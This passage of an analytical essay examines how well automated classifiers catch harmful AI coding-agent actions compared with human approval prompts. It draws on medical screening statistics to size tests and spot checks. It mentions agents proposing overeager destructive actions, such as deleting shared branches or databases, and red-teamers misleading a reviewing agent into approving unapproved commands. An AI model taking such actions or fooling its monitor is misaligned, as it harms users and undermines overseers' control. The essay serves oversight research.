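The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier. Anthropic calls them clearly dangerous, and since they replaced the agent's real commands, the user presumably hadn't asked for anything like them. In real sessions, most of the classifier's misses came from wrongly inferring that the user had agreed. It would have little chance to make that mistake with a command unrelated to anything the user requested.

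Anthropic was also testing a product it was about to make the default, and it chose the commands, the testers and the form of the prompt. This isn't evidence that the counts are wrong. Even considerable bias wouldn't close the gap between 89% and 13.6%, since testers four times as good would still have blocked only 54%. The result is good evidence that the classifier blocks a larger share of blatant dangers than people who click through prompts. But it doesn't establish that only 6 in 1,053 dangerous actions would be net misses for a company whose engineers read their prompts.

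Such a company would first have to decide what its engineers should catch. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and they agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The same action can therefore be a net miss when the filter is compared with one reviewer but not with another.

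### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use rather than an artificial setting. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity or worse that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

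These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

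Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was still optional, and this can distort the comparison. The engineer at Gusto, for example, switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, the manual sessions will contain more harm because the work is riskier, not because the review is worse.

The number of actions per session could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they offer more chances for something to go wrong, so a per-session comparison would understate the classifier's advantage.

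The sample covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic reports no check of the model's grades against human judgement. The results are compatible with auto mode being safer, but a company can't use them to estimate how much safer. A far more informative test would assign the mode at random to similar users and count serious harm across all their sessions.

### Better review instead of less review

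Both comparisons use current approval prompts as the baseline for the classifier. People may do better with a different kind of review. In Claude Code, users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents.

A user who approves a plan makes one decision about many steps. A permission prompt often shows a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative form of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports that paper examined. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched off the prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

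The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch danger in them. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan may also leave out the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user could approve a plan to clean up old branches without learning that the agent would delete branches colleagues share.

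Giving reviewers something concrete to inspect may help. In the same survey, developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, less often approved four sensitive types of action (including destructive commands and reading secrets) without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely.

Experiments with redesigned review have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden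 defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot.

Yan also had another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Compared with participants who approved each action separately, they answered fewer prompts (about 11 instead of 18) but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes.

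A company considering better human review should therefore test it with planted harmful actions, as it would test a classifier. It should also check whether its developers will use the review. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Those sessions have no human reviewer to replace, so every harmful action a classifier blocks is a gain.

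### Why people miss rare harms

Human reviewers miss harmful actions partly because they see them so rarely. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

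The same thing appears to happen to specialists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The second reading also differed in being plainly an experiment with no patients waiting, but the researchers argue that this should have made people less careful.

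When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report them but don't seem to lose the ability to recognise them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before saying that one was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. The shift was larger when the difference in prevalence was larger.

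The true effect may be smaller than this average, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, a sign of possible publication bias. Telling people after every image whether they were right also strengthened the effect, and few reviewers get such feedback at work. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

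Rarity alone can't explain why testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of the dangerous commands. If a tester saw one dangerous command among 50 prompts, the prevalence was 2%, and in laboratory studies at similar prevalence, people usually miss perhaps a third of the targets. But reading commands is a different task from searching images, as people did in those studies, and many of the testers may not have been reading at all.

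### Whether a richer queue helps

If people miss harmful items because they are rare, reviewers should catch more of them in the retained queue, where they are less rare. Bernstein and colleagues give this as one reason for the adjustment.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested radiologists on 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists didn't know the proportion.

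| | Original screening | Rich queue, without AI | Rich queue, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers caught (of 379) | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women correctly not recalled (of 379) | 373 (98%) | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) |

Without AI, the radiologists caught 75 more cancers than the original readers, about half of those missed the first time, but they also recalled 118 more healthy women. A lower threshold for recall would produce this pattern, though the comparison is imperfect because the radiologists weren't the original readers and had no earlier images or patient histories.

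Showing the radiologists the software's verdicts undid part of the change. The software used settings from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its verdicts led the radiologists to drop many false suspicions but also some correct ones. A filter that also advises reviewers can therefore reduce the benefit of the richer queue it creates.

The gain in this study came from raising prevalence to 50%, much higher than a cautious filter would raise it. Mirai would raise the share of reviewed mammograms with cancer from 0.76% to 1.1% at the 0.05 threshold, and to 2.2% at 0.20. Evans and colleagues considered a rise from 0.3% to 1% in their own study too small to affect how radiologists read. If they are right, higher prevalence alone is unlikely to help radiologists find even the 23% of their missed cancers needed to break even at the 0.05 threshold, let alone 30%. Less fatigue or more time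 per image might still help.

Trials of cancer screening with AI change several things at once, so they don't settle how the filter compares with the human reviewer it replaces. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) summarises interim results from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. But the software had also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It did so in the Córdoba trial too, where recalls rose as well.

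Even a small increase in the false alarm rate could matter in a large queue. At the 0.20 threshold, radiologists would read 28,368 mammograms without cancer. If their specificity fell by three percentage points, a tenth of the drop in the Swedish study, they would recall about 850 more healthy women.

Operators can also raise the share of targets in a queue by adding known cases. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

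For agents, a filter can change the prevalence of harmful actions much more. In the example of 10,000 daily actions, it raises the share of harmful actions that reviewers see from 0.1% to 1.8%, still within the range where people in laboratory studies miss about 30% of targets. If reviewers missed 30% of the nine harmful actions the filter retains, 2.7 a day would go ahead after human review, compared with one cleared by the filter.

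Sending reviewers fewer actions could then be safer, even if the filter misses more. Suppose a stricter cut-off sent them only 90 actions, 8 of them harmful. The filter would clear 2 harmful actions instead of 1, but the prevalence would be 9%, and at the laboratory miss rate of 16% reviewers would approve about 1.3 of the 8. About 3.3 harmful actions would go ahead instead of 3.7. The difference is small and rests on borrowed miss rates, but it is a reason not to choose a cut-off from the filter's sensitivity alone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes a similar argument from a model in which every action sent for review uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention.

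Yan's experiment directly tested whether people review agent actions better when a larger share of the queue is harmful. In one group, a model had already cleared 8 harmless actions, so the 44 participants judged only 10, of which 7 were overreach. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the group that judged all 18 actions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected improvement. Harmful actions were far more common in both queues than in a coding agent's, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when their share rises from one in 1,000 to one in 56.

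## Measuring the miss rate before the filter is used

A company can measure its filter's sensitivity only on actions it knows to be harmful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, people have to judge about 100,000 actions to find 100 harmful ones. The other 99,900 help measure only specificity.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

Suppose a filter misses a share *m* of harmful items. The chance that it gets through *n* independent harmful cases without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a perfect score would be surprising, so the tester can rule out a miss rate of *m* or more with 95% confidence. Setting the chance to exactly 5% and solving for *m* gives a simple approximation:

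highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / number of harmful cases, if the filter missed none

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

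The exact formula gives the number of harmful cases that a test needs. The number rises if the filter misses any of them.

| Sensitivity to show | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The company that tolerates one miss a month needs a filter with a sensitivity of about 99.7%. To demonstrate that sensitivity, the filter has to catch every one of about 900 harmful actions in a test. The company's agents propose 10 harmful actions a day, so collecting 900 from its own traffic would take three months and require people to judge 900,000 actions.

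A filter also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One with a true sensitivity of 99.5% has a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases, and one with 99.9% would still fail about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects a few misses should plan a larger test from the start, because adding cases until the filter passes makes it more likely that a filter below the standard will pass by chance.

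A tester who only wants a rough estimate needs fewer cases. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give this formula for a 95% confidence interval:

items needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin of error² × prevalence)

In their example, software finds fractures with an expected sensitivity of 90%, and one X-ray in five shows a fracture. Estimating the sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 692 patients. At the company's prevalence of 0.1%, the same formula gives about 138,000 actions, of which 138 would be harmful. The formula uses an approximation that becomes inaccurate when the filter makes only a few errors, so it's unreliable for sensitivities close to 100%.

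### What the published tests can establish

Auto mode's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. If a company's agents propose 300 such actions a month, the filter could miss about 27 to 90 of them. The interval for synthetic data leaks is much narrower, 4.4% to 7.3%, because Anthropic could generate 1,000 of them, but these leaks are a different kind of harm.

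In a 2023 test by Plesner and colleagues, ChestLink missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal chest X-rays. The interval for its miss rate is 0.4% to 1.7%, about a sixteenth as wide as auto mode's. The measured sensitivity was 99.1%, but the test didn't establish that the true sensitivity was at least 99%. That would have taken about 1,700 abnormal X-rays with the same 10 misses. ChestLink missed one of 617 critical X-rays, so its miss rate for the findings that matter most could plausibly be as high as 0.9%. An operator who wants a separate guarantee for one category of harm, such as deleted databases, needs several hundred cases of that harm.

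A test with few positive cases can be especially misleading when the filter misses none of them. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, ran an early version of Transpara on 9,581 Swedish screening exams, 68 of which had led radiologists to a cancer. Clearing the exams it scored 1 or 2 would have removed 19% of the reading without missing any of the cancers. But with only 68 cancers, the true miss rate could have been as high as about 4.4%.

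The same version did miss cancers at those scores in a larger set. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues had tested it on 653 cancers, and 9 (1.4%) scored 1 or 2. A filter with that miss rate would miss none of 68 cancers about 39% of the time, so the two results are compatible.

Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many synthetic cases the 90.3% sensitivity of OpenAI's reviewing agent is based on. With 100 cases, the interval would be about 83% to 95%, and with 1,000, about 88% to 92%. A published sensitivity is hard to use without the number of harmful cases it was measured on.

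### Where more harmful cases come from

One way to get enough harmful cases without waiting for them to occur naturally is to build an enriched set, which draws extra harmful items from old records so that they make up a much larger share of the test than of real traffic. This needn't bias the estimate of sensitivity. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* compared a full group of patients suspected of having a deep-vein blood clot with smaller samples drawn from the same group. Averaged over 100 simulations, the samples' accuracy estimates were similar to the full group's. For this to hold when testing a filter, the harmful cases must come from a well-defined group that resembles the filter's intended traffic.

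Enriching a test set with harmful actions distorts the false omission rate. If half of the test set is harmful, a filter with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will have a false omission rate of 9.5%. In the company's traffic, where harmful actions are much rarer, the same filter's rate would be about 0.01%. The tester has to recalculate the rate using the real prevalence of harmful actions.

Synthetic cases, like most of OpenAI's, are easy to produce, but they test the filter only on the kinds of harm that the test's designers thought of. They also tend to resemble each other, so a large set provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested AI guardrails on 160 inputs, made by putting each of 40 scenarios into four versions that differed in what the user had authorised. The paper notes that these inputs are not independent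 scenarios. If a developer writes 300 harmful cases as ten variants of each of 30 scenarios, and the filter always gets all ten variants right or all ten wrong, a perfect score provides only as much evidence as 30 independent cases. The true miss rate could then be as high as about 10%, whereas with 300 independent cases the limit would be about 1%.

That paper also kept failed outputs in its totals. One guardrail gave an invalid answer on 67 of the 160 inputs, and leaving those out would have measured it only on the inputs it could handle. When a filter gives no valid answer on a harmful action, the failure is a miss if the surrounding software lets the action run, but not if the software blocks it.

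Planted cases are harmful items inserted into someone's ordinary work, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. They let researchers measure human reviewers under fairly natural conditions. In that study, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, with an interval of about 9% to 13%, but the commands were blatant and Anthropic had chosen them. A larger study of the same kind would narrow the interval without making the commands more typical.

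Adversarial cases are ones that people or other models design to get past the filter. They are the best way to find weaknesses, but the filter's miss rate on them is usually higher than on ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's red-teaming, people and AI systems attacked the product and found ways to mislead the reviewing agent into approving commands that the user hadn't approved. If testers keep only the attacks that succeed, the filter's miss rate on that set is 100% by construction. Any later version will then probably look better on the set even if it is no better overall, so the developer needs fresh attacks to measure progress.

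### Cases that are easier or harder than real ones

Sensitivity depends on which harmful cases are in the test. Statisticians call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. For example, a filter might catch 99% of blatant harmful actions but 60% of subtle ones.

| | Blatant cases | Subtle cases | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test set of mostly obvious harm | 90% | 10% | 95% |
| Real traffic | 50% | 50% | 80% |
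| Adversarial test set | 10% | 90% | 64% |

The filter is the same in each row. Adding more cases wouldn't help, since a test with 10,000 mostly obvious cases would only give a very precise estimate of 95%. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which cases were sampled, but not for a test set made up of the wrong kind of case.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests mostly misclassify people whose condition is close to the cut-off. In its simulated example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in a study that compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, but only 72% in the general population, where more of the infections are borderline. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives a real example in which MRI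 scans for ruptured breast implants appeared far more accurate in studies of patients who already had symptoms.

Medical AI has the same problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, vendors' test sets may contain too many obvious cases and too many images taken under ideal conditions. A test set can also overstate the miss rate. About half of the exams in Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues' test set came from clinical practice instead of screening, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound. The researchers therefore think they may have overestimated the share of screening cancers that the filter would clear. The Swedish screening data don't support that so far. With a cut-off of 5, the filter cleared 7% of the cancers in the mixed set and 10% (7 of 68) in the screening set, though the true screening figure could plausibly be anywhere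 from 5% to 20%.

The best remedy is to report sensitivity separately for each kind of harm and weight the results by how common each kind is in real traffic. In the example, a developer who knew that half of the real cases were subtle could calculate the 80% from any of the three test sets. But to find out how common subtle harm is, the developer would have to look for it among actions that nobody has flagged.

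### Harm that nobody checked for

In many tests, only flagged items get a reference verdict. This partial verification makes a filter look more sensitive than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients who have a scan. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether disease is present, mainly to patients with an abnormal scan.

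| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Disease expected if all had a biopsy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had the disease. If the same share of all 400 patients with normal scans had it, the scan would have missed 50 cases, and its sensitivity would be only 57%.

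This correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because each disease case found after a normal scan counts as ten. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the biopsies had found two such cases instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. They calculate that a single missed case among the women examined would have reduced it to 70%.

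Long follow-up can reveal cases that human reviewers missed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 British women and followed them for 39 months. The software caught 91.3% of the 876 cancers found at the original screening but only about a quarter of the 1,125 diagnosed later, so its overall sensitivity was 54.1%. The 91.3% figure overstates how well the software detects cancer because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed. Some of the later cancers were probably not visible at the original screening, so the 54.1% figure makes the software look worse than it was.

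Anthropic's 52 overeager actions have a similar gap. Someone had refused or flagged each of them, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The real number of unnoticed actions is unknown, but if there were 20 and the classifier would have missed half of them, its miss rate would be 19 in 72, or 26%, instead of 17%.

A company can avoid the problem by running the filter silently before launch, while people still approve every action. Experts can then judge a random sample of the actions the filter would have cleared, much as they would in spot checks after launch. Users' approvals aren't a good substitute for the experts' verdicts because people often approve actions without reading them.

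### Testing the filter and the reviewer on the same items

A company can test whether a filter is at least as good as the reviewer it replaces by giving them separate sets of harmful items or by having both judge the same set. The second method, called a paired design, needs fewer items. With separate sets, the filter might do better only because its items happened to be easier, so the sets have to be large enough for such differences to even out. In a paired design, the difference between their miss rates depends only on the items where they disagree, because items that both catch or both miss affect the two rates equally.

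*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) gives an example comparing two scans for pancreatic cancer, with expected sensitivities of 81% and 90%. A paired study needs 74 patients with cancer to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The paper's formula for separate groups gives about 320 in each group, or 640 in total.

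That saving is the best case, because the example assumes the better scan finds every cancer the other one finds. If the two scans made their mistakes independently, the paired study would need about 314 patients with cancer, which is still about half of 640. Monti and colleagues get a similar result for software with 95% accuracy and a radiologist with 90%. A paired study would need 438 patients, while a study with two separate groups would need 435 in each. Filters and people tend to miss the same items, so the saving in practice should usually be more than half.

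Pairing works only if the reviewer judges each item without seeing the filter's verdict. It also can't measure what happens after a decision, because each item has only one outcome. The MASAI trial therefore needed separate groups to compare interval cancers. It randomised 105,934 women, of whom only 175 had such a cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

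### A margin the filter can fail

A noninferiority test requires evidence that a filter's sensitivity is not much lower than a reviewer's. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of sensitivity they would accept. The filter passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Finding no significant difference between the filter and the reviewer doesn't show that the filter is safe, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

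Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, the filter catches 88%, the two disagree on 12% of harmful actions, and the margin is five percentage points.

| Harmful actions in a paired test | Measured difference | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 200 | −2 points | −6.8 to +2.8 | Fails |
| 1,000 | −2 points | −4.1 to +0.1 | Passes |

With 200 actions, the filter fails the noninferiority test because a loss of more than five points is still plausible. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, which could falsely reassure a careless reader.

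Filters sometimes fail such tests. In the Córdoba trial, which was paired, the AI strategy failed on recalls. Kelly and colleagues set a margin of five points for sensitivity, and Google's software passed easily overall because it caught more cancers than the first human reader. It failed in two subgroups with few cancers. One was women from one band of an index of local deprivation. The software's sensitivity in that group was seven points higher than the reader's, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher, so the evidence was insufficient to rule out a shortfall of more than five points.

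The operator should set the margin according to how many misses it can tolerate. A five-point margin is looser than it may sound. With 300 harmful actions a month, it allows misses to rise from 30 to 45 if the reviewer catches 90% of those actions, or from 3 to 18 if the reviewer catches 99%.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues applied a margin of 0.05 to the AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random exam with cancer as more suspicious than a random exam without it. The AUC reflects both missed cancers and false alarms, so a filter can make up for some of the cancers it misses by preventing false alarms. The filter passed at a cut-off of 5, although it would have cleared 7% of the cancers. At a cut-off of 9, it would have cleared more than a quarter of them, yet the AUC fell by only about 2%. The filter failed narrowly there because the interval reached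 −0.052, just past the margin.

Passing also means little if the reviewer is as weak as the testers in Anthropic's study. A company should also set a minimum sensitivity that the filter must reach regardless of the reviewer's score, and test the filter on enough harmful cases to show that it does.

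## How many cleared items to spot-check

Once a filter is running, a company can look for its misses by spot-checking a random sample of the cleared actions. If a share *p* of the cleared items is harmful (the false omission rate), the chance that *n* random checks include at least one miss is:

chance of finding a miss = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Each check has a 1 − *p* chance of landing on a harmless item, so the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gave the size of a test set of harmful cases, but *p* there was the miss rate, which is much larger than the false omission rate used here. If a filter clears 9,500 actions a day and misses one of the day's 10 harmful ones, finding a miss takes about a thousand times as many reviews among the cleared actions as among known harmful ones.

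| False omission rate | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a miss | For 95% | For 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The table also shows what a company can conclude from a spot check that finds no missed problems. If it checks 299 cleared items and finds none, it can rule out a false omission rate of 1 in 100 or more with 95% confidence, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 remains quite possible.

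A very small sample can't rule out a high rate of damage, even if every item in it is clean. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents did damage in repeated runs of business tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract. In many tasks, the agent did no damage in eight runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate still reached 36.9%. With 16 clean runs, it reached 20.6%. In another task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs would all be clean about a third of the time.

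### Why a fixed percentage is not a standard of safety

The number of cleared items doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if the sample is a large part of the pool, because then each harmless item a person checks noticeably raises the share of harmful items among the rest. In the following table, the false omission rate is always 1 in 1,000.

| Cleared items | Misses among them | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of cleared items checked | Chance that checking 10% finds one |
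|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 95% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 2,590 | 26% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 100 | about 2,950 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 2,990 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

If every operator had to check 10% of cleared items, the smallest would usually find no misses. The largest would have to check 100,000 items, although a sample of about 3,000 would almost certainly include a miss.

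Some medical laboratories choose their samples on this principle. In Ethiopia, health centres check sputum smears for tuberculosis bacteria, and a second laboratory re-reads a random sample of the slides. *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking* (Melese, Jerene and colleagues, 2016) lists the required sample sizes. Where at least 15% of slides are positive, a centre with 301 to 500 negative slides a year submits 62 slides, and one with more than 1,000 negatives submits 69. Where fewer than 5% are positive, a centre with more than 1,000 negatives submits 456.

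Centres with few positive slides need larger samples because missed positives are rarer there. The Ethiopian table assumes that a centre recognises 80% of positive slides. At that rate, a centre that reports 2.5% of its slides as positive misses about 1 slide in 160, and by the formula, a 95% chance of finding a missed slide requires roughly 480 checks.

The centres turned out to recognise about 95% of positive slides, and Melese and colleagues warn that using this figure would make future samples large. At 95%, the same centre would overlook about 1 slide in 760, and finding one of those misses would take about 2,300 checks. Finding a miss therefore takes more spot checks with a good filter than with a bad one.

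Malaria programmes have also moved towards this kind of sampling. *District level external quality assurance (EQA) of malaria microscopy in Pakistan* describes it as preferable to the conventional practice of re-reading all positive slides and 5% to 10% of negative ones. But the Pakistani pilot gave every laboratory the same sample size because calculating one for each was too complicated.

### Checking 2% of a company's cleared actions

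The company in the running example clears 9,500 actions a day, one of which is harmful. If it spot-checks 2% of them, people review 190 actions a day and come across a harmful one about once every 50 days.

In more than half of all months, the spot-checks would find no missed harmful actions. After 5,700 checks in one such month, the company could rule out only a false omission rate above about 1 in 1,900, or five missed harmful actions a day. The filter keeps nine harmful actions a day for human review, so its sensitivity could still be as low as 9 in 14, or 64%.

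A year of checks gives a better estimate. Suppose people review 69,350 actions and find seven misses. Dividing seven by the 2% sampling rate and by 365 days gives about 0.96 misses a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2. The filter's sensitivity is then probably between 82% and 96%. This estimate is precise enough to identify a bad filter, but the filter may have changed several times during the year.

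The company can also work backwards from the number of misses it tolerates.

| To rule out more than | False omission rate | Clean checks needed | Time at 190 checks a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 misses a day | 1 in 950 | about 2,800 | 15 days |
| One a day | 1 in 9,500 | about 28,500 | 5 months |
| One a week | 1 in 66,500 | about 199,000 | 3 years |
| One a month | 1 in 285,000 | about 854,000 | 12 years |

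Spot checks can reveal within weeks that a filter has failed badly, but they can't confirm that it meets a target of one miss a month. Confirming that would take three months without a miss, even if people reviewed every cleared action.

These figures assume that the company draws each action independently. Reviewing whole sessions is quicker, because the checker has to read the user's messages anyway to judge whether the user agreed to an action. But harmful actions in one session often have the same cause, such as a misread instruction, so checking 190 actions from ten sessions gives less evidence than checking 190 that each come from a different session.

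The numbers are similar in breast screening. In the Córdoba trial, the software cleared 19,917 exams, including 11 in which the standard readers found cancer. At that rate, a programme would need to re-read about 5,400 cleared exams for a 95% chance of finding one missed cancer. With two radiologists per exam, that is 10,800 readings, more than a quarter of the readings the software saved. A single radiologist would recognise only about half of these cancers, so with one reader per exam, the programme would need to re-read about 9,900 exams.

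### Checkers who overlook misses

A spot check finds a miss only if the checker recognises it. If checkers recognise a share *s* of the misses they review, the formula becomes:

chance of finding a miss = 1 − (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ

The number of checks needed rises by a factor of about 1/*s*. If the company's checkers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would find a miss about once a year instead of once in 50 days. The clean month would also be weaker evidence, because the company would have to divide the highest plausible rate by *s* too. People assigned to check a sample probably read more carefully than users clicking through prompts, but the company should measure this instead of assuming it.

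American laboratories that screen cervical smears have had this problem. Most re-examine negative smears and report sensitivities well above 95%, but large blinded studies find about 80%, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009). Re-examination caught only 30% of missed smears when any abnormality counted, and none when only more serious abnormalities counted.

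Suppose a laboratory receives 100 abnormal smears and recognises 80 of them. If it then re-examines every smear it called negative and catches 30% of the misses, it finds 6 of the 20. It would calculate its sensitivity as 80 out of 86, or 93%, without any sign that 14 abnormal smears remain undetected.

Renshaw and colleagues prefer a quick look before the full examination. At McGill University Health Center in Montreal, staff spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears, and a different person then examined each smear fully without knowing the first result. The laboratory could then calculate how often the quick look had caught the abnormal smears that the full examination found. If the quick look catches half of them, and also flags five abnormal smears that the full examination missed, the full examination probably missed about ten in total. With this correction, the laboratory's sensitivity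 was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next.

A company can make a similar correction by mixing retained actions into the spot checks and estimating *s* as the share of the known harmful ones that checkers recognise. This estimate will probably be too high, because people tend to overlook the same actions as the filter. If checkers recognised only 5.2% of the filter's misses, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would find a miss about once every 2.6 years.

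Mixing in other items also hides the original verdict. A checker who knows the filter has cleared an action has reason to expect it to be harmless. WHO has published a comparison from tuberculosis laboratories in two states. Their apparent sensitivities were 99.7% and 98.9% when rechecking was not blinded, but 86.7% and 84.7% when it was random and blinded. The comparison is imperfect because the two rounds took place four years apart and the first didn't use random samples.

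In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Polish researchers mixed 374 suspected misses with 866 other slides so that the expert reviewers couldn't tell which were under suspicion. This more than tripled the number of slides to review.

Checkers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, the company will get about two false alarms a day but only one real miss every 50 days, so someone has to confirm each flag. In Ethiopia, a second expert re-reads every slide on which the original result and the recheck disagree. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, a third expert reads the slide, and any two matching expert readings decide the result.

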